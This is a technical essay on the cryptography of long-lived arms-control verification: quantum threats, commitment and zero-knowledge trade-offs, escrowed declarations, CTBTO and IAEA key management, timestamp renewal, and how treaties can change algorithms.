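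Even a 1,024-bit curve would add little protection. Breaking it would take almost 5,000 logical qubits and about 64 times as long, or about 19 hours instead of Google's 18 minutes. An attacker who has to do the computation only once can wait that long. The need for more qubits might delay the attack, but Babbush and colleagues advise assuming that little time will pass between the first break of a 256-bit curve and the first break of a 1,024-bit one.

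### Mosca's inequality for a treaty signed in 2028

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test of whether an organisation has started replacing its cryptography in time. Let $x$ be the number of years for which the protection must last, $y$ the years it will take to move to new algorithms, and $z$ the years until a capable quantum computer exists. The organisation is too late if

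$$x + y > z.$$

Suppose two states sign a treaty in 2028 and exchange the locations of sensitive sites under elliptic-curve encryption. The locations must stay secret for 20 years, and the states need five years to replace the encryption. Then $x + y = 25$, so they are safe only if no capable machine exists before 2053. If one arrives in 2035, it can decrypt everything they sent between 2028 and 2033, including locations sent in 2033 that have been secret for only two of the required 20 years.

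The result changes if the states worry only about forged proofs. Suppose B relies on each proof on the day it arrives and never returns to it. Then $x$ is zero, and the states need only compare $y = 5$ with $z = 7$. They finish two years before the machine arrives. If they argue about the replacement for three extra years, they finish one year after the machine arrives, and A can forge proofs during that year. But if an inspector may ask A in 2058 to open a commitment made in 2028, the protection has to last thirty years.

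Nobody knows $z$. IonQ says it will have a fault-tolerant system of 10,000 physical qubits in 2027, and it expects machines of the size in its study around 2028. IonQ benefits from an early date because it sells both quantum hardware and products that protect against quantum attacks. If it is right, $z$ is roughly zero for this treaty. That looks optimistic given the reliability of existing machines, but their reliability no longer justifies planning as if a machine will not arrive until the 2050s.

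The parties may get little warning. Babbush and colleagues expect quantum computing programmes to become more secretive as they approach success. They also argue that progress comes in jumps, as engineers overcome one barrier after another. By the time someone publicly breaks a 32-bit curve, it may be too late to start replacing the 256-bit ones. Pappalardo and colleagues are more hopeful about intermediate tests. They propose a discrete logarithm modulo a 512-bit prime, which their design would solve with 6,656 cat qubits. That is almost a quarter of the number needed for a 256-bit curve, so passing the test might give only a short warning, and a secret programme would not disclose the result.

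If the parties to a new treaty choose post-quantum algorithms from the start, they create no vulnerable records and, unlike a bank or an army, have no existing equipment to replace.

### Official dates for migration

Governments have set dates for their own systems. These come from plans published in 2024 and 2025:

| Body | Dates |
|---|---|
| NIST, United States (draft, November 2024) | RSA-2048 discouraged after 2030; all RSA and elliptic-curve schemes for signatures and key exchange disallowed after 2035 |
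| NSA, for national security systems (updated 2024) | New equipment must support the post-quantum suite from January 2027; transition complete by 2035 |
| National Cyber Security Centre, United Kingdom (March 2025) | Plans ready by 2028; most important systems moved by 2031; all by 2035 |
| European Union roadmap (June 2025) | Work begun by the end of 2026; high-risk systems moved by the end of 2030; as many others as feasible by the end of 2035 |

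Google's own timeline ends earlier, in 2029, according to *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026).

All four government plans predate the 2026 estimates, and officials have since called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the operators of America's most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move. A joint statement by the NSA and two other American bodies said the recent discoveries by AI companies posed no immediate and widespread threat. The next day, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies had joined the call. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption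 warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised moving quickly.

These dates give treaty negotiators a practical argument against elliptic curves. A thirty-year treaty that took effect in 2028 and relied on them would run until 2058, 23 years after NIST's proposed cut-off. An American delegation would be asking a rival to trust algorithms that the US government planned to ban for most of the treaty's life.

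### What a quantum computer changes, and what it leaves alone

Recorded messages lose their secrecy first. A rival can store encrypted traffic today and read it once it has a quantum computer, if the sender and receiver agreed on their key using a discrete-logarithm method. Babbush and colleagues note that ElGamal commitments, a variant that resembles encryption, lose their hiding, while Pedersen commitments lose only their binding. A rival that has kept every Pedersen commitment since 2028 therefore still can't learn from them which silos were full. Archived Groth16 proofs don't reveal this either, if the prover checked the reference string. A state with limited time should therefore replace its encryption before worrying about the contents of old proofs.

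Forgery, by contrast, makes every new proof under the old parameters and every new opening of an old Pedersen or KZG commitment worthless as evidence, but it can't change what a verifier has already accepted. The victim may never notice, because a missile count has no balance that forgeries would eventually drain, as a pool of coins does.

A proof keeps its value if it certainly existed before any quantum computer could have forged it. If A proved in 2030 that at most 500 of its silos were full, and the first capable computer appeared in 2036, B can still rely on that proof in 2050. To do so, B needs evidence of the proof's date, in a form that a quantum computer can't forge. A signature based on discrete logarithms would not be enough, because the computer's owner could sign a new proof and backdate it. A SHA-256 hash of the proof, printed in a newspaper in 2030, would work, and the parties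 can renew such evidence over time.

Proofs become suspect from the date the machine first worked, which may be years before anyone outside the programme heard of it. If a state announces a machine in 2036, its rivals have to consider that it may have been running since 2034, and treat proofs from those two years with suspicion. Older proofs remain good evidence, but only for their original claims. The 2030 proof still shows that no more than 500 silos were full, but if A opens its Pedersen commitment for silo 317 as "empty" in 2040, B has no reason to believe it.

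## How long secrecy, binding and soundness must last

Suppose that in 2030 state A commits to an entry recording the contents of a silo and proves that its total is within the limit. State B accepts the proof the same day. B may ask A to open the entry at any time until 2045, and the silo stays in service until 2070. The proof has to be sound for one day, the commitment has to be binding for 15 years, and an entry that A never opens has to stay secret for 40. A codebreaking advance in 2050 would come too late to help A cheat, but it could still expose every unopened entry. Soundness has to last longer only if B keeps the proof as evidence and can't show when it was made.

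People often confuse how long secrecy, binding and soundness must each last. Grin's *Introduction to Switch Commitments*, written for a cryptocurrency that hides payment amounts, argues that binding matters only when someone creates a transaction, whereas hiding must last forever. That is reasonable for a payment that the network checks at once. But in a treaty, A may open a commitment decades after making it, and if binding has been broken by then, A could choose which value to reveal.

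The time between committing and opening can also be short. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, outlines a scheme in which a state periodically shows that randomly selected silos are empty, with satellites watching. If the state opens each entry within a week of committing to it, binding has to last only that week. Halevi and Micali point out in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* that a quick opening can protect the receiver even if the sender could break the scheme given more time, for instance if the sender can factor the relevant number but not within an hour.

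### Why a commitment cannot guarantee both

A guarantee is unconditional if it holds even against someone with unlimited computing power, and computational if it holds only against someone with limited power. *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) gives a short proof that a commitment between two parties cannot be both unconditionally binding and unconditionally hiding.

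Suppose A publishes a perfectly hiding commitment $C$ to the word "full". B, with unlimited time, can try the word "empty" with every possible random string. If no combination produced $C$, B would know the silo was full, and the commitment would not be perfectly hiding. So at least one string must open $C$ as "empty". A, with unlimited time, can find that string too, so the commitment is not perfectly binding.

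The proof assumes that each party sees everything the other sends. Both guarantees are possible with many parties. For example, A could divide its record among several neutral states so that no small group of them could read or alter it. But A and B would then have to trust for decades that those states would not collude, which rivals may find harder to accept than a mathematical assumption. Damgård and Nielsen add that sending quantum particles instead of ordinary messages does not by itself solve the problem.

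Unconditional binding also limits how short a commitment can be. If each commitment fits only one set of records, there must be at least as many possible commitments as possible sets of records. A 32-byte Merkle root cannot be unconditionally binding for a large file, because a huge number of possible files share each root. The root is useful only because nobody can find two files with the same root.

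### What each scheme loses after a break

A Pedersen commitment $g^m h^r$ hides unconditionally and can lose only its binding. An ElGamal commitment can lose only its secrecy. It consists of two numbers,

$$(g^r,\; g^m h^r).$$

With the toy values used earlier ($g = 2$, $h = 13$, $m = 1$ for "full" and $r = 5$, modulo 23), A publishes (9, 8). The 8 is the Pedersen commitment, which a cheat could open as "empty" with $r = 2$. The 9 rules this out, because $g^2 = 4$, not 9. But someone who knows that $h = g^7$ can compute $h^5 = 9^7 = 4$ and divide 8 by it to get $2 = g^1$, which reveals that the silo is full.

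The trapdoor that lets a prover lie under Pedersen's scheme lets a verifier read the data under ElGamal's, so who can safely choose the parameters depends on the scheme. In Damgård and Nielsen's general description, the verifier generates them if the scheme is unconditionally hiding, the prover generates them if it is unconditionally binding, and the other side checks them.

Hash functions can provide either guarantee without discrete logarithms. The simplest hash commitment hashes the word together with a random string. If the hash behaves like a random function with 256-bit outputs, a 256-bit string is too short to hide the word reliably from an unlimited rival. On average, one string makes the wrong word match a given commitment, but about 37% of the time none does, and the rival then knows the contents for certain. With a 512-bit string, each of the two words matches with about $2^{256}$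 strings, and the two counts differ by only about one part in $2^{128}$. The commitment is then statistically hiding, meaning that even an unlimited rival gains only a negligible advantage.

Real hash functions might not behave so well. Halevi and Micali warn that a function can be free of findable collisions and still leak some bits of its input. Their construction avoids this risk. To commit to $m$, the 256-bit hash of a record, the prover picks a random string $x$ of 1,540 bits and a random table of bits $A$, then chooses $b$ so that, modulo 2,

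$$Ax + b = m.$$

The prover publishes $H(x)$, $A$ and $b$, which total about 290 bytes, and opens the commitment by revealing $x$ and the record. Even a rival with unlimited computing power can't determine $x$, because $x$ is 1,284 bits longer than its hash. The remaining uncertainty about $x$ makes $Ax$ an almost perfect mask for $m$. To change the record, the prover would have to find a collision.

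Moni Naor's 1991 scheme gives unconditional binding instead. It uses a generator $G$ that stretches a 256-bit seed into 768 random-looking bits. The verifier first sends a random 768-bit string $R$. The prover then picks a seed $s$ and sends $G(s)$ to commit to 0, or the bitwise XOR $G(s) \oplus R$ to commit to 1. The prover can cheat only if there are two seeds $s$ and $s'$ with $G(s) \oplus G(s') = R$. There are $2^{512}$ pairs of seeds and $2^{768}$ possible values of $R$, so the chance that such a pair exists is at most $2^{-256}$.

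| Commitment | Unconditional or statistical | Computational | After a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedersen | Hiding | Binding | Binding lost |
| ElGamal | Binding | Hiding | Secrecy lost |
| Hash with enough randomness | Hiding | Binding | Both should survive |
| Naor, with a strong generator | Binding | Hiding | Both should survive |

States that want to add up committed numbers may still prefer Pedersen's scheme. Ruffing and Malavolta (2017), in *Switch Commitments*, propose commitments that users can treat as computationally binding at first and switch to stronger binding if doubts arise. Grin's version hides an ElGamal commitment inside the random exponent of a Pedersen commitment. With $j$ as a third public number, the prover picks $r'$ and sets

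$$r = r' + H(g^m h^{r'},\; j^{r'}).$$

After the switch, a prover who opens an entry must also reveal $r'$, and the verifier recomputes the hash. A quantum computer can find a false $r$, but it can't easily find a false $r'$ that satisfies this equation. Grin calls its unswitched commitments perfectly hiding, which is slightly too strong, because someone who could evaluate the hash an unlimited number of times could rule out values of $m$ that no $r'$ fits. This matters little for a treaty, because a machine that only computes discrete logarithms could neither read the unopened entries nor falsify them.

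### Secrecy that outlasts the mathematics

Everlasting secrecy means that data stays secret even if the adversary gains unlimited computing power after the exchange ends. *Everlasting Multi-Party Computation* (Unruh, 2012) uses this definition of everlasting security because nobody can predict which schemes will fail several decades later. Under this definition, the parties need to judge only what their rivals can do today.

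The cryptographer Pointcheval makes the same division for electronic voting. Checks on the count guard against attacks during the election, but votes should stay private forever. Perfectly hiding commitments are one way to achieve both. *Practical Everlasting Privacy* proposes a weaker standard for elections, which assumes that a future attacker will have more computing power but less data, because nobody recorded the traffic between voters and the server. That standard is too weak between treaty partners, because B receives A's commitments officially and will keep them.

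Public-key encryption can never provide everlasting secrecy, since an unlimited attacker can work out the private key from the public one. Encryption with a shared key can, but *Everlasting Multi-Party Computation* notes that the key must be as long as the messages. If A opens an entry for B by sending the opening under elliptic-curve encryption, a third state can record the message and read the entry if it later breaks the encryption. A perfectly hiding commitment doesn't prevent this. The two governments could instead exchange discs of random key material by courier, or send the openings themselves by courier.

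*Long-term Security and Universal Composability* (Müller-Quade and Unruh, 2007) shows that a common reference string is not enough for commitments or general zero-knowledge arguments that keep secrets from an attacker who later has unlimited computing power and also remain secure alongside any other protocol. The second requirement is demanding, and the result is not an attack on Pedersen commitments. But two states that run many protocols at once should have the whole combination analysed rather than rely on separate security proofs for the parts.

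### The same choice for proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs have this trade-off because they rely on commitments. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed how to prove in zero knowledge any statement that has a short, checkable justification, by turning it into a map-colouring puzzle. The prover claims to know how to colour the map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. In each round, the prover shuffles the colours at random and commits to the colour of every region. The verifier names one border, and the prover opens the commitments to the two regions beside it.

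If no valid colouring exists, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 1,000 borders, the verifier has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of checking such a border each round, so after 28,000 rounds a cheating prover's chance of escaping detection is below $2^{-40}$. An honest prover reveals only two random, different colours per round. The other colours stay inside commitments that the verifier can keep for ever.

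If the commitments are unconditionally binding, even a prover with unlimited computing power can't change a colour after hearing the question, so the protocol is a proof in the strict sense. The protocol is only an argument if they are unconditionally hiding, but then even a verifier with unlimited computing power learns nothing from its archive. *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments for NP from Any One-Way Function* (Nguyen, Ong and Vadhan, 2006) sets out which combinations are possible. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

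| Soundness | Secrecy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Computational | Statistically binding commitments, which any one-way function can supply |
| Computational | Statistical | Any one-way function, with many exchanges; collision-resistant hashing reduces these to a fixed number |
| Statistical | Statistical | Possible only for a restricted class of statements |

The restricted class in the last row contains, roughly, the statements that a prover could either prove or disprove to a verifier in a few exchanges. Few researchers expect it to include every statement that has a short justification. Nguyen and colleagues prefer arguments with statistical secrecy, because a cheating prover has to break soundness during the exchange, while a rival can keep attacking secrecy long afterwards.

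Groth16 with a checked string and Bulletproofs already have that form. A treaty that insisted on statistical soundness would have to give up very short proofs, since these depend on short commitments that a prover with unlimited computing power could open in several ways. Longer proofs would be acceptable for a thousand silos.

### A map of North Korea in 32 bytes

Arms-control researchers have faced these questions when designing stepwise disarmament. The United States wants North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations, but the declaration would also be a target list if talks collapsed. Philippe, Glaser and Felten propose in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* that North Korea commit to a complete declaration immediately and open it piece by piece.

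A grid with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart covers the country, which gives $7 \times 6 \times 60^2 = 151{,}200$ points. Each point has its own leaf in a Merkle tree. Its two coordinates, written as nine binary digits each, form the 18-digit path from the root to that leaf. Perhaps 100 to 200 leaves describe real sites, and the rest contain commitments to "nothing here". The diplomats hand over only the root.

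The outer message in each site's entry contains a random number from the host, another from the inspectors, the site's type, coordinates and status, and the hash of an inner message. The inner message lists warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. North Korea can therefore reveal that a site exists years before it reveals the site's inventory, and opening one site's entry discloses nothing about the others.

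The grid also helps with sites that North Korea might not declare. If the United States sees suspicious activity, it names the coordinates, and North Korea must open the outer layer of that leaf. If the site was declared, it goes on the list for later inspection, and if it wasn't, a special inspection is triggered at once.

Philippe and colleagues discuss how an attacker might read the declaration by reversing the hash function, or change it by finding collisions. They consider collisions the more typical failure because older hash functions have usually failed that way, and they note that experts had expected the SHA-1 collision for years before it was found. They propose combining several hash functions and, if doubts arise, making the commitments again with new ones. They don't discuss quantum computers, but hashing protects the escrow fairly well against those too.

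They also say that a new collision attack would threaten past declarations only if it let an attacker match an existing hash. But a host could also have prepared two versions of an entry with the same hash in advance, like the two logbooks for silo 317. If the inspectors supply their random number shortly before the deadline, the host has little time to search for such a pair. The inner message should also contain a fresh number from the inspectors, or the host could prepare two inventories in advance. It also needs a long random string from the host. Without it, inspectors who had opened the outer layer could work out small warhead counts by testing guesses.

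### Thirty years of warhead records

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the idea to a "passport" for every American and Russian warhead. Whenever a warhead moves or undergoes maintenance, its owner sends a Merkle root over the details and a Groth16 proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. Each root also covers the previous one for that warhead, and the other state can later ask to see selected fields.

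The design places the outputs of SHA-256 and a Russian GOST hash side by side to avoid relying on one country's standard. Perry and Zhukov say that a weakness in one function does not affect overall security. This is true for binding, since a cheat would need two records that collide under both functions, but not for secrecy, because a leak in either output exposes the data. Philippe and colleagues mention more elaborate combinations that preserve each property if at least one function has it.

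The random strings that hide the fields all come from one long-term key per country. Anyone who stole a country's key, or broke the function that expands it, could test guesses about thirty years of warhead movements. Generating each string independently would prevent this. With 96 random bytes for each of 16 fields, Perry and Zhukov's example of 10,000 updates a day would need about 170 gigabytes over thirty years, which fits on one ordinary disc.

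Perry and Zhukov also let the verifier discard proofs after checking them, because the prover can make them again. But a Groth16 proof made after a quantum computer exists will not be evidence that its claim is true. Keeping all the original proofs, with evidence of their dates, would take about 42 gigabytes, compared with the 22.3 gigabytes they budget for the other records.

For warhead declarations, I would make secrecy unconditional. Storage sites and weapon designs can remain sensitive for half a century, and a state cannot take back what its rival has archived. By contrast, the parties can renew a commitment before its binding fails, and inspectors can still count real warheads.

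There is also a good argument for making binding unconditional instead of secrecy. In a disarmament escrow, the host has agreed to reveal everything eventually, so secrecy only has to outlast the schedule, while binding has to last until the final opening. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, want old records so that a state can later show a warhead's history. Unconditional binding is feasible even for the Korean grid. With Naor's scheme, committing to one bit per grid point, for whether a site exists there, would take 14.5 megabytes, though the host would have to hand over every commitment rather than just a root. I would still choose secrecy for North Korea, because the schedule may collapse, and fear of that collapse is the reason for the escrow. Two states with a firm timetable and mobile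 weapons, whose old locations soon become useless, could reasonably choose binding.

### AI secrets age at different speeds

Estimates of how quickly AI secrets lose their value are largely guesswork. A model's weights probably lose most of their commercial value within a few years, as better models appear. A training method can stay valuable for longer if the developer still uses it. Some secrets lose little of their sensitivity over time. Medical records in the training data remain sensitive while the patients live, and weights that could help someone build a biological weapon remain dangerous however outdated the model is.

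A model with 405 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, fills 810 gigabytes. An unconditionally binding commitment to arbitrary weights of that size would have to be at least as long, so binding for the weights has to be computational. Keeping the weights secret is less of a problem, because a 32-byte root cannot contain 810 gigabytes. However, someone could use the root to confirm a guess, which is a greater danger for short secrets such as a learning rate or the name of a dataset. Commitments to these need long random strings.

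If most of the secrets do become less sensitive over time, escrow becomes attractive for AI too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes cryptographic escrow among its concepts. A developer could commit to its weights and records now and hand them over in five years, when inspectors could repeat parts of the training without a zero-knowledge proof. This would be a useful second check, but it can't replace timely verification, because five years may be too late to discover a forbidden training run.

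The figures that decide compliance are much smaller than the weights. Using Naor's scheme, state A could commit to each training run's total computation, as a 64-bit number, in about six kilobytes. On the same day, it would use an ordinary zero-knowledge argument to prove that the total matches the Merkle roots. The argument only has to be sound until state B accepts it. After that, no advance in codebreaking could let A change the total. If the number's secrecy failed in 2050, a rival would learn how much computation an obsolete model had used.

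An AI treaty should therefore make binding unconditional for these totals, and use statistical hiding for the weights, data and methods. A government might still want unconditional secrecy for its totals, for example if they revealed the scale of an ongoing military programme. It would then have to accept that B can trust an old total only while the hash function remains unbroken.

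## Replacing the cryptography while a treaty is in force

Some of the algorithms chosen at the start of a thirty-year treaty will probably become insecure before it ends. The parties need a way to replace them without interrupting verification. They also need rules for deciding when to do so, because a state that has secretly broken an algorithm will want everyone to keep using it.

### The test-ban network changes its signatures

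The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs the monitoring network, which had 306 certified facilities according to *Disaster Recovery in the CTBTO* (Sudakov, 2025).

*Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, by Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues, describes how the stations sign their data. In 1999 the organisation's secretariat adopted the American Digital Signature Standard, with the hash function SHA-1 and keys of up to 1,024 bits. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues announced a collision attack on SHA-1, and after 2013 NIST no longer allowed SHA-1 or 1,024-bit keys for new government signatures. The secretariat proposed a staged move to ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version of the standard. In 2018,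 13 years after the attack, it tested the change at stations including those in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine. The paper gives no date for finishing the move.

The specification seems to have changed before the stations did. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) already lists ECDSA and SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, for station data.

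Most of the obstacles were mundane. The signing devices at the stations needed a software update to run ECDSA. In 2017 the manufacturer of the preferred device announced that it would stop making it, so the engineers also had to support another one. The new card was much cheaper, at 56 euros compared with more than 1,000 for the old device. Miljanovic and colleagues describe handling keys and certificates as a frequent source of trouble. People still do part of this work by hand. In April 2026, CTBTO's three-day course *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* taught operators to generate keys and install certificates.

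The web has also been slow to replace old cryptography. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC097* (Zacharopoulos, 2026) reports that 26 certificate issuers voted unanimously in January 2026 to end the remaining uses of SHA-1 signatures in web certificates. Researchers had published the first SHA-1 collision almost nine years earlier.

The delay did not necessarily let anyone forge test-ban data. To exploit a collision, a host would have to make a sealed sensor sign one of two messages prepared in advance, and it cannot control every bit of a seismometer's readings. The 1,024-bit primes were more dangerous because, after one large computation for a prime, an attacker can extract the keys that use it one after another. Forged data would still have to pass a separate check described by Sandia, in which analysts watch for sudden changes in a station's background and compare its signals with the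 rest of the network. The host controls only its own stations, and a large explosion also reaches stations in many other countries.

A mistake during replacement can also remove a station from event detection. If an operator installs the wrong certificate, the station's signatures fail verification, and the data centre does not use its data to detect events until someone corrects the mistake.

The CTBTO will have to repeat this process, because Shor's algorithm breaks ECDSA as well. Signatures in ML-DSA, the new American standard, are at least 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 for ECDSA on a 256-bit curve. A station that signed a message every ten seconds would send an extra 20 megabytes a day over a network that Miljanovic and colleagues call bandwidth-constrained.

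### Seals that report to the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Some of its equipment reports from sites where no inspector is present. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues) describes four generations of an electronic seal that Sandia developed for this purpose. If someone opens the sealed container, the seal sends inspectors a message through the site operator's building, so it has to sign and encrypt everything.

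In the oldest design, each seal shares secret keys with the inspectorate, and staff load them by hand. Anyone who steals the keys can forge messages. In the second, the seal generates its own signing key and never releases it, but sends the matching public key over the operator's network, where the operator might substitute another. The third design prevents this with a device that signs each seal's public key in a secure place before the seal goes into the field. In the fourth, the seal and the inspectorate can agree on new encryption keys remotely at any time, using temporary key pairs. They then discard these pairs, so someone who later extracts the seal's permanent key still cannot read messages recorded earlier.

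For routine key changes, the newest design is clearly the best because nobody has to visit the site. A quantum computer would partly reverse this ranking. If the temporary key pairs use RSA or elliptic curves, an operator who recorded the exchange could use a quantum computer to work out the encryption key. The oldest seals rely only on shared keys, which Grover's algorithm barely weakens. They also use less power, which matters for a seal that has to run for years on a battery.

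*Quantum Information Science And Its Implications For International Safeguards* (Gariazzo, Poczatek and colleagues, 2021) reviewed every data-security requirement the IAEA had published and recommended near-term steps. The agency then listed quantum computing among possible risks in the programme for its 2022 safeguards symposium. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), which lists the capabilities for which the agency seeks outside support, includes remote data transmission and the detection of breaches in unattended equipment, but not a move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency may be planning such a move within its regular budget, which the list does not cover.

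### Renewing a thirty-year record

Suppose the sensor in silo 317 signs the report "empty" in 2028, and an inspector may need to rely on it until 2058. The signature will not stay secure that long. The parties can keep the signature usable as evidence with time stamps, which are signed statements that a certain hash existed on a certain date. Both states should sign each stamp, since neither would accept the other's word for the date.

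Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard published in 2007, sets out how to keep such evidence alive. Before an old method fails, the archive makes a new stamp that covers the old evidence. The failure dates in this example are invented:

| Year | What the new stamp covers | Methods | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | The report and the sensor's signature | SHA-256 and an elliptic-curve signature | Signature fails in 2036 |
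| 2034 | The 2028 stamp | SHA-256 and a post-quantum signature | SHA-256 fails in 2049 |
| 2047 | The report, the sensor's signature and both stamps | New hash and new signature | Both still secure in 2058 |

The 2034 renewal needs to cover only the old stamp, because SHA-256 still ties that stamp to the report. The 2047 renewal must hash the report itself again, because SHA-256 will soon stop providing that link. An archive that kept only the hashes could not do this.

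In 2058 the inspector checks the stamps from newest to oldest. The newest stamp is secure, so everything it covers existed in 2047. The 2034 stamp's methods were still unbroken in 2047, so that stamp is genuine and the 2028 stamp must have existed by 2034. Nobody could forge elliptic-curve signatures in 2034 either, so the sensor's signature is genuine and the report dates from 2028.

Suppose the parties argue about algorithms and don't make the first renewal until 2039. A quantum computer has existed since 2036, so its owner could have written a false report in 2037, forged the sensor's signature and both states' signatures on the stamp, and dated everything 2028. The late renewal proves only that the bytes have not changed since 2039. It can't prove when the report was made or that the sensor made it, and neither can any later renewal.

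A late second renewal might do less harm if the attack of 2049 only finds collisions. The inspector would then have to worry only about pairs of reports that somebody prepared in advance, using the same attack in secret. If the attack can match an existing hash, every report that the parties have not yet rehashed loses its protection.

Since a break may stay secret, the parties should renew the timestamps as soon as they accept a better method, without waiting for signs of weakness. Perry and Zhukov's design would produce about 64 gigabytes of warhead records and proofs in thirty years. An ordinary computer can hash that much in a few minutes, and a Merkle tree lets one timestamp cover all of it. The same renewal preserves old Groth16 proofs, as long as the archive also keeps the reference string and the verification key.

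### Commitments that are still closed

A timestamp on an unopened commitment does not protect it if A later learns to open it in two ways. The timestamp proves that the commitment existed in 2028, but both openings will match the stamped value.

Ahto Buldas, Matthias Geihs and Johannes Buchmann published a remedy in 2017. While the old scheme is still secure, A uses a stronger scheme to commit to the record together with the random string that opens the old commitment. When A eventually opens the record, B checks that the opening fits both commitments.

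In the toy Pedersen example, A committed to "full" with $r = 5$ and published 8. In 2034 A makes a hash commitment to the pair (full, 5). In 2040 A finds with a quantum computer that (empty, 2) also opens the 8, but can no longer use that pair because the hash commitment contains (full, 5). If A had secretly owned the quantum computer at the 2034 renewal, it could have put (empty, 2) into the hash commitment without B ever knowing.

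Ordinary binding is not quite enough to prove this secure. It prevents A from finding two openings of the new commitment, but A might still publish a value in 2034 without knowing any opening, then find a convenient one after breaking the old scheme. Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann therefore require a stronger property, that anyone who produces a valid commitment must already know its contents. A treaty could get the same protection by requiring A to prove in zero knowledge, on the day of the renewal, that it knows the contents of the new commitment and that they open the old one. The proof has to be sound only on that day, and it would also expose a state that fills its new commitments with nonsense.

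None of this helps with secrecy, because B still has the old commitments.

### Requiring two algorithms at once

Renewal works only if the parties act before a failure. A combination of two algorithms protects them against a failure they do not know about, but it does not protect every property:

| Combination | Holds if either part holds | Holds only if both parts hold |
|---|---|---|
| Two signatures, both required | Protection against forgery | |
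| Two hashes of the same input, side by side | Binding | Hiding |
| Record split into two random shares, each committed under a different scheme | Hiding | Binding |
| Two exchanged keys, mixed into one encryption key | Secrecy of messages | |
| Two zero-knowledge proofs, both required | Soundness | Secrecy of the private input |

Signatures are the easiest case. The sensor in A's silo can sign each reading twice, with one algorithm chosen by each state. B then has to trust only the algorithm it chose, because forging a reading would require breaking both algorithms. The two signing keys should be independent, so that breaking one algorithm reveals nothing about the other key.

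Using two hashes side by side, as in Perry and Zhukov's warhead records, protects binding but not hiding. It also adds little strength while both functions are sound. Hash functions of the usual design process a message block by block, and in 2004 Antoine Joux showed that finding a collision in two such 256-bit hashes at once takes only about $2^{135}$ steps, compared with $2^{128}$ for one of them and $2^{256}$ for an ideal 512-bit hash.

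Feeding the output of one hash into the other is shorter but worse, because two records that collide under the inner hash give the outer hash the same input and so collide under the combination too.

Halevi and Micali's commitments hide the record whatever hash function they use, so they avoid the conflict between binding and hiding. The prover can make one commitment with each state's hash function, using fresh random strings for each. Neither reveals anything, even if both functions are broken, and the pair stays binding as long as one function is sound. Together they take up about 580 bytes.

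The verifier has to require both the old signature and the new one. If it accepts either during the migration because some stations don't yet have the new software, a forger can choose the weaker of the two. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many secure web connections to use 512-bit primes, a relic of American export rules from the 1990s, because servers still accepted them. A treaty should therefore give each station a date after which the old signature alone no longer counts.

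### Setups on a schedule

The parties can also update a structured reference string on a fixed date each year, with every state adding a secret. An attacker who steals one year's secrets then cannot forge proofs under the current string if at least one secret added in another year remains safe. Each proof should name the string it uses. The parties should accept new proofs only under the current string, and keep the old strings and keys to check old proofs.

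A state that misses a year should not be able to stop the update. The others can go ahead without it, and its earlier contributions still protect it. With Groth16, the parties could update only the second phase in most years, which is less work but leaves them dependent on the old first phase.

Updates do not give lasting protection against a quantum computer or a mathematical break, so the parties should also keep a post-quantum proof system in reserve. Each state would practise by using it to prove one real declaration a year. In an emergency, the parties could then switch to software that both sides had already reviewed and run.

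### Who can block a change

The test-ban treaty has three ways of changing its rules, and one unwilling state has a different amount of power in each:

| What changes | What it takes | What one objecting state can do |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty itself | A majority of all parties with no negative vote, then ratification | Block the change |
| Technical parts of the protocol and its annexes | No objection within 90 days of a favourable recommendation | Send the decision to the next annual conference |
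| Operational manuals | Approval by the Executive Council, a body of 51 states | Nothing by itself |

Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the Executive Council has up to 90 days to make its recommendation on a technical change. If nobody objects within the next 90 days, the change normally takes effect 180 days after the states receive notice of its approval. The whole process takes about a year, but an objection could extend it to two. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* leaves the technical requirements for stations to the operational manuals, so replacing a signature algorithm should need only the Council's approval.

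Algorithm names belong at this level. If the treaty text specified SHA-1, a single state that had broken SHA-1 could keep it there forever.

Easy changes carry the opposite risk, that a state will press for an algorithm it can break, as the NSA may have done with Dual EC. For signatures, and for hashes used in unconditionally hiding commitments, the treaty could let either state add an algorithm but require both to agree to remove one. A state that distrusts the current algorithm could then add a second without explaining why. If either state had secretly broken the second, it would gain nothing, because a forger would still have to defeat the first. Using both algorithms would require some extra data and code, and battery-powered devices might need an exemption.

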